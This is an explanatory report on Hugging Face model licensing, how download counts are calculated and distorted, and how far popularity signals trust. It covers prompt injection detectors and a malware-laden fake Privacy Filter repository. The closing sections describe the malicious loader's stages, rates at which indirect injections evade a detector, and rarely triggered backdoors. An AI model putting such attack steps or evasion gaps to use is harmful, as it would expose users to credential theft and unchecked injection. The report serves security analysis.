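The table makes ordinary software look better than it is. Models entered the permissive group because of their labels, but applications entered it because ScanCode had found a permissive licence in their files, which almost guaranteed that they would have some licence text. A fairer comparison uses all the models and applications in the 124,278 chains. There, 93.4% of models and 39.8% of applications had no licence file, a ratio of a little over two to one, compared with nearly twelve to one in the table. Earlier studies cited by Jewitt and colleagues found no licence file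 in 34% of GitHub repositories, and incomplete licensing in 7% to 15% of the packages in three large software registries.

The search probably missed few files. The researchers looked for likely filenames rather than scanning whole repositories, but when they compared the two methods on 364 model repositories, the filename search missed every licence in only eight. They suspect the design of the hubs explains most of the difference. GitHub projects conventionally keep a licence file at the top level, while Hugging Face has a metadata field for the licence, and many uploaders evidently fill in only that field.

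### Whether a label without a file is a licence

Jewitt and colleagues argue that the licence text contains the permission and its conditions, so omitting the text makes the permission ambiguous and may return the work to ordinary copyright, under which nobody else may copy it. Some users share this worry. In *License*, SharkWipf told a publisher that weights without a stated licence were "technically legally unusable", even though the accompanying code was under Apache-2.0. The publisher promised to declare Apache-2.0 explicitly in the repository, including in the card's metadata, and so treated the label as a way of granting a licence.

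That is probably right when the publisher owns the work. The Apache licence comes with a short notice for authors to put in their source files, which names the licence and links to the full text. A label with a link does much the same. The main difference is that the label has no copyright line, which could matter because the licence defines the work it covers as one whose copyright notice shows that it is under the licence. Even so, a publisher who labelled a model Apache-2.0 would have trouble persuading a court that people who relied on the label were infringing.

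The missing text matters more for MIT, which requires copies to include "the above copyright notice", because a label alone contains no such notice. In *Applying MIT license to the repository*, shantanukshire proposed a 19-line licence file for another prompt injection detector, made by the company deepset. An outsider who writes such a file has to guess whose name to put in it, so it is better for the publisher to supply the file.

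The audit also applies one standard both to companies that release their own weights and to publishers who build on someone else's model. Apache-2.0's conditions bind only people who pass on someone else's work. A company that releases its own weights without the licence text inconveniences its users but breaches nothing, whereas a fine-tuner who omits the text from weights built on another company's Apache-2.0 model has not met the conditions. HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026) is subject to these conditions because it offers converted copies of Protect AI's model, with no retraining. The file layout in its card lists only model and tokenizer files. To comply, HikmaAI would need to include the LICENSE file from Protect AI's repository and state what it changed.

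Jewitt and colleagues then took the few models that had both a licence text and a copyright notice and searched for the same notice in the applications that used them. Of 2,104 links between such a model and an application, only 121 (5.75%) kept the notice. For links between datasets and models, 16 of 58 (27.59%) did.

These percentages show that developers rarely pass attribution down the supply chain, but they are not rates of infringement. An application that loads a model by name usually contains no weights, because the user's computer downloads them from the hub when the program runs. In that case the developer has not distributed the model, so Apache-2.0's conditions on distribution do not apply. They do apply to a vendor that ships the weights in an appliance or container image. The audit did not separate the two cases. It also searched for exact wording, so it missed any rephrased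 notices.

### How labels change along the chain

A complete licence file can still state the wrong licence if the model's training data or base model came with stricter terms. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licences along 232,270 chains from datasets through models to GitHub applications. They sorted the licences into seven categories, including permissive licences, copyleft licences (which require derived works to use the same terms), share-alike licences (which are similar but weaker), and machine-learning licences with use restrictions, such as Llama's.

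Of the chains studied, 62.3% pass through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence. When the unlicensed item was the dataset, the model had a definite licence in 88.8% of chains. Most cases in which a model acquired a licence that its dataset lacked come from a few popular datasets, with the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5% of them.

The researchers' "no declared licence" category includes the label `other` as well as blank fields. One of their main examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs declared as training data for 243 models in the sample, 208 of which have a definite licence. Hugging Face's *ImageNet* page labels the dataset `other`, but people who request access must agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. For a company checking a model, these terms are worse than a blank field, which leaves open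 the possibility that the owner would allow commercial use.

In the 87,639 chains where every item had a recognised licence, permissive licences stayed permissive from dataset to application 95.1% of the time. Every category with substantial obligations was kept less than 7% of the time. Share-alike licences stayed share-alike in 739 of 15,678 chains. Machine-learning licences were often kept from dataset to model (55.8%) but rarely from model to application (4.2%). For example, 314 of the 321 licensed applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with use restrictions, did not keep a machine-learning licence.

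About 91% of the licences in the GitHub projects that the same group examined a year earlier were permissive, so permissive terms would appear to survive about nine times in ten even if developers ignored upstream licences and chose their own out of habit. The 95.1% therefore does not show that developers take care to preserve permissive terms. Together, the two figures suggest that developers' choice of licence depends very little on what they build on.

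A change of licence category is also not necessarily a breach. An MIT licence on an application normally covers only the developer's own code, and any model the application loads stays under its own terms. A breach requires an act such as distributing a Llama model without a copy of Meta's licence agreement.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tried to count actual conflicts by giving a program rules about which licences can follow which. The program found conflicts in 17.5% of links from datasets to models, 35.5% of links from models to applications, and 25.0% of links from datasets to applications. The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the rules used. For the same links, the European Union's licence compatibility rules gave 3.2%, and rules from an earlier academic study gave 1.1%.

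Most of the difference comes from machine-learning licences, which the older rules hardly cover. Nearly 85% of the conflicts between models and applications involved a model under such a licence and an application under a permissive one. But Jewitt and colleagues accept that an application's code may have a different licence if the model's terms accompany it. The 35.5% is therefore best read as the share of links worth checking, and the share that actually breach a licence is unknown.

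### Working through MiniLM

Jewitt and colleagues' clearest example of relabelling is sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. It is not a security model, but its unusually complete metadata makes it useful for practising the check. It is labelled Apache-2.0, and its repository has no licence file. The model card lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence, three have share-alike terms and nine have other declared licences. Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 GitHub applications that use the model.

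One of the 21 datasets is MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web passages. A copy of its hub page, Microsoft's *ms_marco*, shows no licence label. At the original source, Microsoft offers the data for non-commercial research only, "without extending any license", and warns that it may not own the rights in the underlying documents. These terms may conflict with the Apache-2.0 label, but a user who checked only the hub page would record just a missing licence.

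A model's licence conflicts with its training dataset's licence only if the dataset's terms also apply to the model's weights. Many publishers assume that they do not. One reply in a forum thread started by kaushalshetty called it the common intuition that a model can have its own licence, independent of its dataset's. In the card for some models trained on a share-alike database, alexmelekhin says the checkpoint can be under Apache-2.0 because it neither includes the database's content nor gives access to it. The card adds that users must still give the attribution that the database licence requires.

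This reasoning is plausible for a small classifier, which outputs only a label or a score, but weaker for a model that can reproduce passages of its training text. It also does not cover contract claims. Microsoft's terms bind whoever uses the dataset, so a company that trained a commercial model on MS MARCO may have broken its agreement even if the weights contain nothing of Microsoft's. Someone who only downloads the finished model made no such agreement. Their main risk is that the publisher withdraws the model or changes its label, which is a good reason to save a dated copy of the licence page.

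### What the samples leave out

The two 2026 studies cover only models that declare their training datasets or descend from a model that does. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare datasets themselves. The studies would have excluded OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which names none. The samples are also skewed towards popular models, and they include only applications with public Python code on GitHub, so they omit software such as a bank's internal tools.

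It is unclear which way leaving out models without listed training data biases the results. Publishers who list their data may be more careful than average, in which case the models left out are probably worse. However, listing the data also exposes conflicts that would otherwise stay hidden. The chain percentages can also count one popular dataset thousands of times, and ImageNet alone reaches 1,709 applications. The finding that 62.3% of chains include an unlicensed item therefore does not mean that 62.3% of models do.

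In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models, following links between base and derived models instead of links to datasets. They found that more than half of the licence fields were empty, and trained a program to predict the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags. Adding the predicted licences raised the share of incompatible licence patterns from 34.8% to 36.8%.

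This is weak evidence that unlabelled models are not much worse than labelled ones. The program learned from labelled models, so it would tend to reproduce their patterns. A predicted licence also gives a user no rights, since the publisher never granted it.

### How likely enforcement is

Courts do enforce open-source conditions. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 American case that treated such conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 Paris appeal court decision awarding damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating a copyleft licence. In the case closest to a missing notice, a Milan court held in 2023 that a company had lost its permission and was infringing because it had not complied with a version of the permissive BSD licence.

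These cases concerned conventional software. None of the cases cited in the two 2026 papers was about a model repository without a licence file. Such a case seems unlikely, because the person with the right to sue is usually the publisher who left the file out. A claim is more likely from someone further up the supply chain, such as the owner of a base model whose notices a fine-tuner removed, or from a company that buys the publisher and takes a stricter view of its rights.

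Training data has led to much larger claims. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, the court held that training on the books was fair use, an American exception to copyright, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the people who used its models paid none of it.

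A company that runs a labelled guard model on its own servers therefore faces little legal risk from a missing licence file. A vendor that ships the weights to customers faces more risk, because it has to meet the distribution conditions and rights holders can see its product. Even then, a customer's lawyer will probably ask for the licence file before a rights holder does.

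## What a download count measures

A model's page on Hugging Face shows a "Downloads last month" figure near the licence label. It counts requests to Hugging Face's servers for particular files, so it doesn't measure the number of users. In May 2025 the figure for Protect AI's prompt injection detector was 228,378. One machine can send thousands of these requests, and a large company can use a model for years after sending only one.

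### The counting rule

Model repositories hold many files, and makers often split a large model's weights across several of them. Counting every file would make one person fetching one model look like a crowd. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* describes how the hub avoids this:

1. A program that needs a file sends the hub a request. A GET request asks for the file itself, and a HEAD request asks only for details such as its size and version.
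2. The server checks whether the file is one of the repository's "query files". By default this means `config.json` or one of a few similar files.
3. If so, the server adds one to the count, whether the request was a GET or a HEAD. Requests for any other file add nothing.

The developers of a software library can replace the default with their own rule, and two kinds of repository get special treatment:

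| Repository | Files that count |
|---|---|
| No special rule | `config.json`, `config.yaml`, `hyperparams.yaml`, `params.json`, `meta.yaml` |
| NeMo, NVIDIA's library | Every file ending in `.nemo` |
| GGUF | Every GGUF file |
| Diffusers, an image-generation library | `model_index.json` and any weights file at the top level |

Most of these details come from documentation dated October 2024, but the rule still appears to apply. Hugging Face's *Integrate your library with the Hub*, as of August 2026, lists the same default files plus `params.json` and still allows custom rules. It says that if loading a model takes three files, the library developer's rule should cover only one of them, or the count will be too high. A June 2026 forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, includes a review of the documentation that describes HEAD requests and GGUF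 files the same way.

The GGUF rule works well when someone downloads one file. But a GGUF repository often offers the same model at several levels of precision, and cloning a repository with ten such files adds ten to its count.

A download count covers a single repository, so a model's use may be spread over several counts. The original, duplicate and compressed versions of CyberSecQwen-4B, for example, each have their own. Loading an adapter, by contrast, should also add to the base model's count.

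### Loading a model that is already on disk

Hugging Face's Python client, which most programs use to fetch models, keeps a copy of each downloaded file in a cache. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing* claims that only the first download counts, because later runs use the cached copy.

Loading a cached model normally adds one to its download count, although no weights are transferred. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the client sends a request even when it already has the latest version of a file, to check for a newer one. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from an older version of the client, shows that this is a HEAD request for the file. If the file is `config.json`, the request counts as a download.

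Users can load a cached model without sending the request that the hub counts by setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1`, which stops all calls to the hub, or by passing the option `local_files_only`. The client also skips the request if the program specifies a version by its full 40-character commit identifier and already has the files. Fixing the version this way is good security practice because later changes to the repository cannot reach the user unnoticed, but it also means that users who do so add less to the download count than those who don't.

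In July 2026, version 1.22.0 of the client reduced the number of requests further. According to Hugging Face's *[v1.22.0] Sandboxes, faster downloads, and a rebuilt CLI*, the function for fetching a whole repository now saves the list of files. When it reloads a version it already has, it makes one call to find the current commit, instead of one request per file. That call is not for a query file, so it probably doesn't count as a download. Programs that load files one at a time skip the HEAD request only for files in Xet, the hub's storage system for large files, and `config.json` would not normally be one of those.

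Some models' counts may therefore fall as users upgrade, even if use stays the same. The effect will be gradual, because many systems run old versions of the client. The *huggingface hub* page on pepy.tech, which tracks Python package downloads, showed in May 2026 that version 0.36.2, from the older 0.x series, was the most downloaded over the previous quarter, with 14.7% of the total.

### A worked example

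In a hypothetical example, a small software firm has 40 test machines, and each loads a guard model once a day. A bank downloads the same model once, copies it to its own storage and installs it on 5,000 servers.

| | Machines running the model | Counted requests in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 40 | 40 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Bank | 5,000 | 1 |

The bank runs the model on 125 times as many machines, and the software firm adds 1,200 times as much to the count.

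These totals assume one counted request per load. In the client's source code, a first download sends a HEAD request for a file's details and then a GET request for its contents. If the server counts both, as the written rule implies, the totals become 1,240 and 2. Companies often wipe test machines after every run. If this firm did so, every load would be a first download and its total would be 2,400.

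Even 1,200 downloads is high for the hub. About half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads in total, according to Hugging Face (2026), while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads by the firm's test machines alone would move a new model out of the bottom half on the fifth day.

Protect AI's detector was downloaded 228,378 times in a month, or about 7,600 times a day. About 320 machines reloading it every hour could produce that many downloads. The public figure does not show whether the downloads came from machines like these or from 7,600 different people a day.

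### Other sources of overcounting

Automated tests are probably a common cause of inflated counts, since many development teams run them after every code change. Servers that start and stop with demand also inflate counts if they load the model from the hub each time they start. AI World, which publishes analyses of hub data, notes that the public figures include repeat downloads by the same user, some made deliberately to raise the count.

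Hugging Face's own systems have also added to download counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed about 11 downloads. A staff member explained that the hub's hosted service for trying out models was loading it, and offered to see whether the company could exclude such loads. The exchange is old, and the service may work differently now.

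### Use that the count misses

Organisations with strict security rules often keep an internal mirror, a server that fetches a model once and distributes it to everyone inside. The hub receives only the mirror's requests. It receives none when people get a model from a cloud provider's catalogue or another hub. For instance, NVIDIA's catalogue also lists Meta's Llama Guard 4, and downloads from there don't add to Meta's count on Hugging Face.

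These gaps matter more for security models than for most others, because users who need privacy or offline operation have good reason to copy a model once and then disconnect.

Even on Hugging Face, some downloads go uncounted because the counting rule doesn't cover every file. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a model's owner found that the count included neither direct downloads nor downloads through the Python client. It did include downloads of a dummy `config.yaml` that had nothing to do with the model.

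A wrong tag can have the same result. In the thread about counts stuck at zero, a publisher had uploaded two models in July, each with a `config.json`, but their monthly counts were still zero long afterwards. Hugging Face's support team traced the problem to a "colpali" tag, and the counts appeared once the publisher removed it. The tag had presumably made the hub apply another library's counting rule. A count of zero on an established model is therefore more likely to result from faulty metadata than from nobody having tried it.

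### The 30-day figure and the all-time figure

The download count on a model's page covers the last 30 days, and it falls whenever a busy day drops out of that window. The count for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b fell by almost 90% between April and August 2026, a drop of about 1,500 requests a day. Many users may have left, but one large automated system could also have caused a drop of that size if it stopped reloading the model or started using a local copy.

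The hub keeps an all-time figure too, but its programming interface leaves this out unless the user asks for it. A member of staff gives the method in *I tried querying downloads_all_time for some models using HF API Model Info*. For Protect AI's detector, a request for both figures looks like this:

```
from huggingface_hub import model_info

m = model_info("protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2",
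               expand=["downloads", "downloadsAllTime"])
print(m.downloads, m.downloads_all_time)
```

The first number counts downloads over 30 days, although its name doesn't include the period. People who mistake it for the all-time total can think a model has lost past downloads when it has only been downloaded less that month.

### The June 2026 revisions

An all-time count ought never to fall. In June 2026, however, a user who was saving the all-time figures of popular models every day noticed that several were going down:

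| Model | 8 June | 13 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's download count fell by 693,748 in five days, although nobody had deleted or renamed the repositories. If people were still downloading the model, more than 693,748 downloads must have been removed from the count, because new downloads would have offset part of the fall.

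Staff replied in the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* that the decrease was "a known issue" and that the team was working on it, but they did not give a cause there. Another participant suggested possible causes, including the removal of automated traffic, a change to the counting rules and a fault in the software that adds up the totals. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct. If Hugging Face was removing automated traffic, the lower figures are more accurate, but if the software was at fault, the earlier figures may have been right.

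Download counts fell by different amounts for different models, so the falls also affect comparisons. Two models with similar totals could have swapped ranks that week even if the number of people using each had not changed.

### Counting by address

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads differently. *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all files fetched from one IP address within five minutes count as a single download, whichever files they are. If the 40 test machines in the invented example shared one address and all fetched a dataset every midnight, they would add one download a day, or 30 in 30 days, compared with 1,200 for a model.

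The dataset method still counts a machine that downloads a dataset every hour as 24 downloads a day, and it can count many people in one office as a single download. Until September 2024, the hub instead counted calls to its own dataset-loading function and left out its own automated tests, so dataset counts from before and after the change are not comparable. Dataset counts are also not comparable with model counts.

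Some repositories publish both the number of downloads and the number of IP addresses they came from. Bioconductor, which distributes software for biologists, is one example. Its *Download stats for annotation package scAnnotatR.models* (2024) records 497 downloads from 18 addresses in June 2024 and 21 downloads from 20 addresses in September. June had nearly 24 times as many downloads as September, but from slightly fewer addresses. Model pages on Hugging Face don't show the number of addresses.

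### What publishers can see

For years, publishers knew little more than their users did about how their models were being used. In *Analytics for model downloads*, James reported having a model with a million downloads but being unable to tell people how others were using it. Hub staff replied that, for privacy reasons, they did not log which user downloaded which model.

Publishers can now pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes two levels:

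- Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can export a daily count for each of their models and datasets. These figures still include repeat downloads by the same user.
- Enterprise Plus customers can buy logs with one line per request. Each line has the time, the type of request, the country, the software that sent it and a scrambled identifier, which stands for the account if the user was logged in and for the IP address if not.

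With the request logs, a publisher can count distinct identifiers and separate HEAD requests, which are mostly checks, from GET requests, which fetch files. In the invented example, the logs would show that the software firm's 1,200 requests came from a few identifiers at most, and that nearly all were checks. The count is still only an estimate of users, because a whole company may share one address, and one person may appear several times by working from home, from an office and while logged in. The logs also omit the bank's 5,000 servers, which never contact the hub.

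Hugging Face shows an organisation how much data each member has downloaded, but not from which repositories. A company that wants to know which models its staff have downloaded has to keep its own list.

### What an outsider can reconstruct, and how to keep a record

Public download counts show roughly how much traffic a model gets and, if recorded regularly, whether that traffic is rising or falling. They do not show how many people or organisations are behind the traffic, who they are, or whether they run the model in production or only in tests. Hugging Face cautions researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons. A model with a million downloads a month almost certainly has more traffic than one with a thousand, but a 20% difference between two models means very little.

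The public interface also provides no history, so anyone who wants a trend has to start saving figures:

1. Request both figures at the same time each day, and save them with the date and the repository's full name, including the account.
2. Save the commit identifier and the tags as well. *Model download statistics* lists both among the fields that the same request can return. A change of tag may explain a sudden jump, or a count that stops at zero.
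3. Subtract the previous day's all-time figure from the new one to estimate the day's downloads.
4. If the result is negative, record it as a revision and leave that day's estimate blank. Entering zero would hide the revision.

The last step detects only revisions larger than the day's new downloads. If the hub removes 10,000 old downloads from its count on a day when it adds 12,000 new ones, the record shows 2,000 downloads, which looks like an ordinary quiet day.

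The 30-day figure helps to find these. If Aₜ is the all-time figure on day t and Dₜ is the 30-day figure, then without revisions

Aₜ − Aₜ₋₃₀ = Dₜ

because both sides add up the same 30 days. A small difference may only mean that the hub updates the two figures at different times. A large one suggests that the hub has revised one of them, and that the daily estimates for that month are unreliable even where they are all positive.

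## How far popularity is evidence that a model can be trusted

Many people treat a high download count as a recommendation, with some reason. If thousands of teams run a guard model, some will notice that it fails to load or blocks harmless messages, and they can tell the maker. Such feedback seems to have helped Protect AI's prompt injection detector. When Protect AI built the second version, it drew on feedback from users of LLM Guard, its scanning toolkit. In a later comparison by other researchers, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), the first version classified 78.9% of prompts correctly and the second 93.6%.

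Users mostly find faults that get in their way. A false alarm blocks the work of someone who may then complain. A missed attack usually leaves no trace, so a detector can let through many attacks without anyone reporting them. Ordinary use is even less likely to reveal a planted behaviour that only appears after a rare trigger phrase.

The argument also assumes that a high count means many real users. The best evidence for this is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which compares downloads of about 1,500 leading open-weight language models with the number of derived models and with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. The report describes all its usage data as "strongly correlated" with downloads but gives no coefficient. The broad trends agree. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and their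 share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

The match is looser for individual makers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2% of that traffic within about a month of its release, with no comparable rise in downloads. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero between January and August 2025, while its Llama models remained second in total downloads. (OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most-used models, so "zero" means that no Llama model was among them.)

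Lambert and Brand also left out models that do not generate text, including classifiers such as Protect AI's detector. Their finding is better support for comparing large model families than for choosing between two guard models.

### Adoption, quality, safety and authenticity

Someone deciding whether to trust a model has several separate questions, and a download count helps with some much more than others.

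| Question | What a high count adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption: do people use it? | A fair amount, if nobody has inflated the count | Known products that depend on it |
| Quality: is it accurate on this task? | A little | A test on the user's own data |
| Safety: are the files and weights free of harmful behaviour? | Very little, beyond making obvious faults less likely | File scans and tests of the weights |
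| Authenticity: did the named maker publish it? | Almost nothing | Confirmation from the maker |

Whether a model is accurate and whether it is safe to run are separate questions. A genuine, widely used detector may be inaccurate on a bank's customer messages. A re-upload may contain the original weights, and so be just as accurate as the original, but include a script that steals passwords.

### How developers choose models

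*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a review of earlier research, cites an interview finding that popularity affects model choice more than maintenance or quality does. Such interviews tend to reach unusually active people. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), researchers contacted the 50 paying and 50 regular Hugging Face users who had published the most models, and the participants had each published between 4 and 2,500.

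A newer survey gives popularity a smaller role. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, asked 50 people who publish language models and 95 developers who use them how important ten kinds of information were. These are the shares who called each one critical:

| Information | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
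| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and similar signals | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Only about 5% of invited users and 7% of invited publishers responded, and people may not know what influences them. Popularity can also affect a choice before anyone compares documentation or size. The hub lets users sort search results by downloads or likes, and a developer who does so and reads only the first ten model cards has already excluded the less popular models.

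The survey also weakens the argument that many users will find faults. When checking a base model, only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users audit it by hand or inspect the weights. More rely on the hub's metadata (60.0% and 40.0%) or the maker's reputation (48.0% and 24.2%). Very few people may therefore have inspected a popular model.

Researchers use popularity as a shortcut too. *PTMPicker* (2025) describes a tool for choosing models. To evaluate it on "well-maintained and widely adopted" models, its developers kept only those with at least 2,000 downloads in the previous month, which cut 253,561 models with model cards to 5,069. The threshold is a sensible way to get a manageable sample, but it doesn't test whether the models are well maintained.

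Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, treat high downloads as a sign that the community uses and trusts a model, but warn that automated systems can inflate them. On their list, the most downloaded text-generation model on 30 September 2025 was GPT-2, a 137-million-parameter model from 2019, with 11.6 million downloads in 30 days. Meta's even smaller OPT-125m came second, with 8.1 million downloads but only 218 likes. Few people would choose either model for its answers today. Lambert and Brand point out that developers often use a small model in automated tests to stand in for larger ones, and such tests probably explain much of the traffic.

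### What popular models have in common

Download counts agree only loosely with likes, which might seem a useful check because a person has to log in and click. Wu and colleagues compared the two for 66,909 models, which were all the public models on Hugging Face in February 2026 except those less than 180 days old, smaller than 300 MiB or with fewer than two likes. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means that both measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Many heavily downloaded models therefore get few likes, and vice versa.

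The researchers then looked for features that distinguish popular models. For each measure, they compared the top 10% with the bottom 80% and left out the models in between. They recorded 31 features of each repository, such as the length of the model card, the number of files at the top level, the total size and whether the model was quantised. They trained several classifiers to tell the groups apart, and the best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

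The random forest had an AUC of 0.861 for downloads, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one 86.1% of the time. It did less well at picking out popular models from the whole set. About 61% of the models it labelled popular were popular, and it found 44% of all the popular ones.

To see which features mattered, Wu and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time and measured how far the AUC fell:

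| Feature shuffled | Fall in AUC for downloads |
|---|---|
| Length of the model card's text | 0.035 |
| Model size | 0.027 |
| Number of GitHub links | 0.024 |
| Number of files at the top level | 0.013 |

The median model card was 451 words long for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. Removing the most-downloaded 1% of models barely changed the results, so a few extreme download counts do not explain them.

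This study doesn't measure quality, because nobody ran the models. The classifier predicts one kind of popularity from the appearance of a repository, and neither depends directly on whether the model gives correct answers. One feature records whether the metadata reports any test results, but not whether the results are good. It is also unclear whether long model cards attract users or whether makers with many users take more trouble over their cards.

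Someone publishing a fake model can easily copy the features linked to popularity. They can paste a 451-word model card, with its code examples and GitHub links, into a new repository in a minute.

### Popularity compared with accuracy

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most-downloaded models for sentiment analysis, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, on three public datasets. The correlation between a model's download rank and its F1 score was never above 0.27. The team then collected 1,000 Reddit comments and had four students label them, so that the models could not have trained on the answers. On these comments, the correlation was 0.266 with downloads and 0.136 with likes.

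The share of the model card that was fully completed correlated much more strongly with popularity (0.619 with download rank) than with performance (at most 0.231 with F1 score). This is consistent with the importance of model cards in the larger study.

The true link between downloads and accuracy may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. The top 100 models had over 99.99% of the downloads, so the order of the other 400 depends on tiny counts that one automated job could change. Some models were also scored on tests they were not made for. Kadasi and colleagues give the example of a German sentiment model that ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1 score on one set of English tweets. It may still work well for the people who use it.

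Popularity also helps people avoid bad models, even if it does not lead them to the best one. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 models from four families on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the best official version, which most people download, ranked 41st on average. A random pick ranked about 271st, which implies a family of roughly 540 models and puts the official version in the top 8%. In the other three families, the same calculation puts the best official version between the top 5% and the top 21%.

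But in every family, some fine-tunes with few downloads did better. One Llama fine-tune scored 96.0% on school mathematics problems, against 83.2% for the official version. Over 90% of these better models had no documentation of their particular strengths, so users were unlikely to find them. Some of the advantage may come from luck or training on similar questions, since the researchers picked the highest scorer out of hundreds on well-known public tests.

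Neither study covers guard models. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested several, including Protect AI's popular detector, though they did not compare the results with download counts. Besides ordinary attacks, they used 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security or look like attacks. At the detectors' default settings, the results were:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Difficult harmless prompts flagged |
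|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 85.8% | 21.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 80.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (Meta) | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 42.0% | 18.0% |

Shire and Kim warn against ranking all four together, because they consider the two Meta models broader safety classifiers. The harmless prompts are also a stress test, so the false alarm rate in normal traffic should be lower. Even so, Protect AI's detector missed about one attack in seven, while in the company's own tests it missed about one in 400. Some of the benchmark's attacks come from public datasets, and Protect AI doesn't name most of its training data, so the detector may even have been trained on some of them.

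The detector's results also vary with the type of attack. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, it caught all 300 attacks that disguised their wording, but only 78.9% of indirect injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. For a company protecting an assistant that reads web pages, that figure is more informative than any download count.

The same detector's page showed 19,850 monthly downloads in December 2024 and 228,378 in May 2025. A company that accepted only models with at least 100,000 monthly downloads would have rejected it in December and approved it five months later. The increase may reflect thousands of new users or only a few hundred machines that reload the model every hour. Neither would make a given set of weights more accurate.

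### The fake Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI released Privacy Filter, the security vendor HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, then one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. They made one important change, telling users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. The attack then went through these steps:

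1. `loader.py` created a dummy model and printed fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary loading script.
2. A function whose name suggested a checksum test turned off a security check on web connections and fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attackers could change this command without touching the repository.
3. On Windows, the script ran the command in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS this step failed without an error message.
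4. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights, told Microsoft Defender to ignore certain files and installed the final program.
5. That program collected saved passwords and login cookies from browsers, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and files holding other credentials. It also took screenshots and sent everything to the attackers' server.

HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and use another machine to change every password that was stored on it. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

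By then, the fake had reached first place in the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern. Some of the suspicious accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical malicious script on 24 April, two days after OpenAI's release.

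From these observations, HiddenLayer inferred that the attackers had "almost certainly" inflated the numbers to make the repository look legitimate. The evidence for fake likes is strong, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that look machine-generated. The evidence on downloads is less direct, because the report does not include request logs or addresses that would show where they came from. HiddenLayer based that inference on the fake likes and on how large the download count was and how fast it grew.

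The speed at which the fake gained downloads does look suspicious. Lambert and Brand give a benchmark for leading language models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, which is Privacy Filter's size range. The tenth most-downloaded of these a week after release had about 24,000 downloads. The fake had 244,000 in 18 hours, about ten times as many. Producing them would have been easy, since they required fewer than four requests per second, which one computer can send.

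Comparing downloads with likes would not have exposed the fake, which had about 366 downloads per like. In the September 2025 figures from Sayed and Schuldt, Meta's genuine Llama 3 8B had 335 monthly downloads per like, and OPT-125m had more than 37,000.

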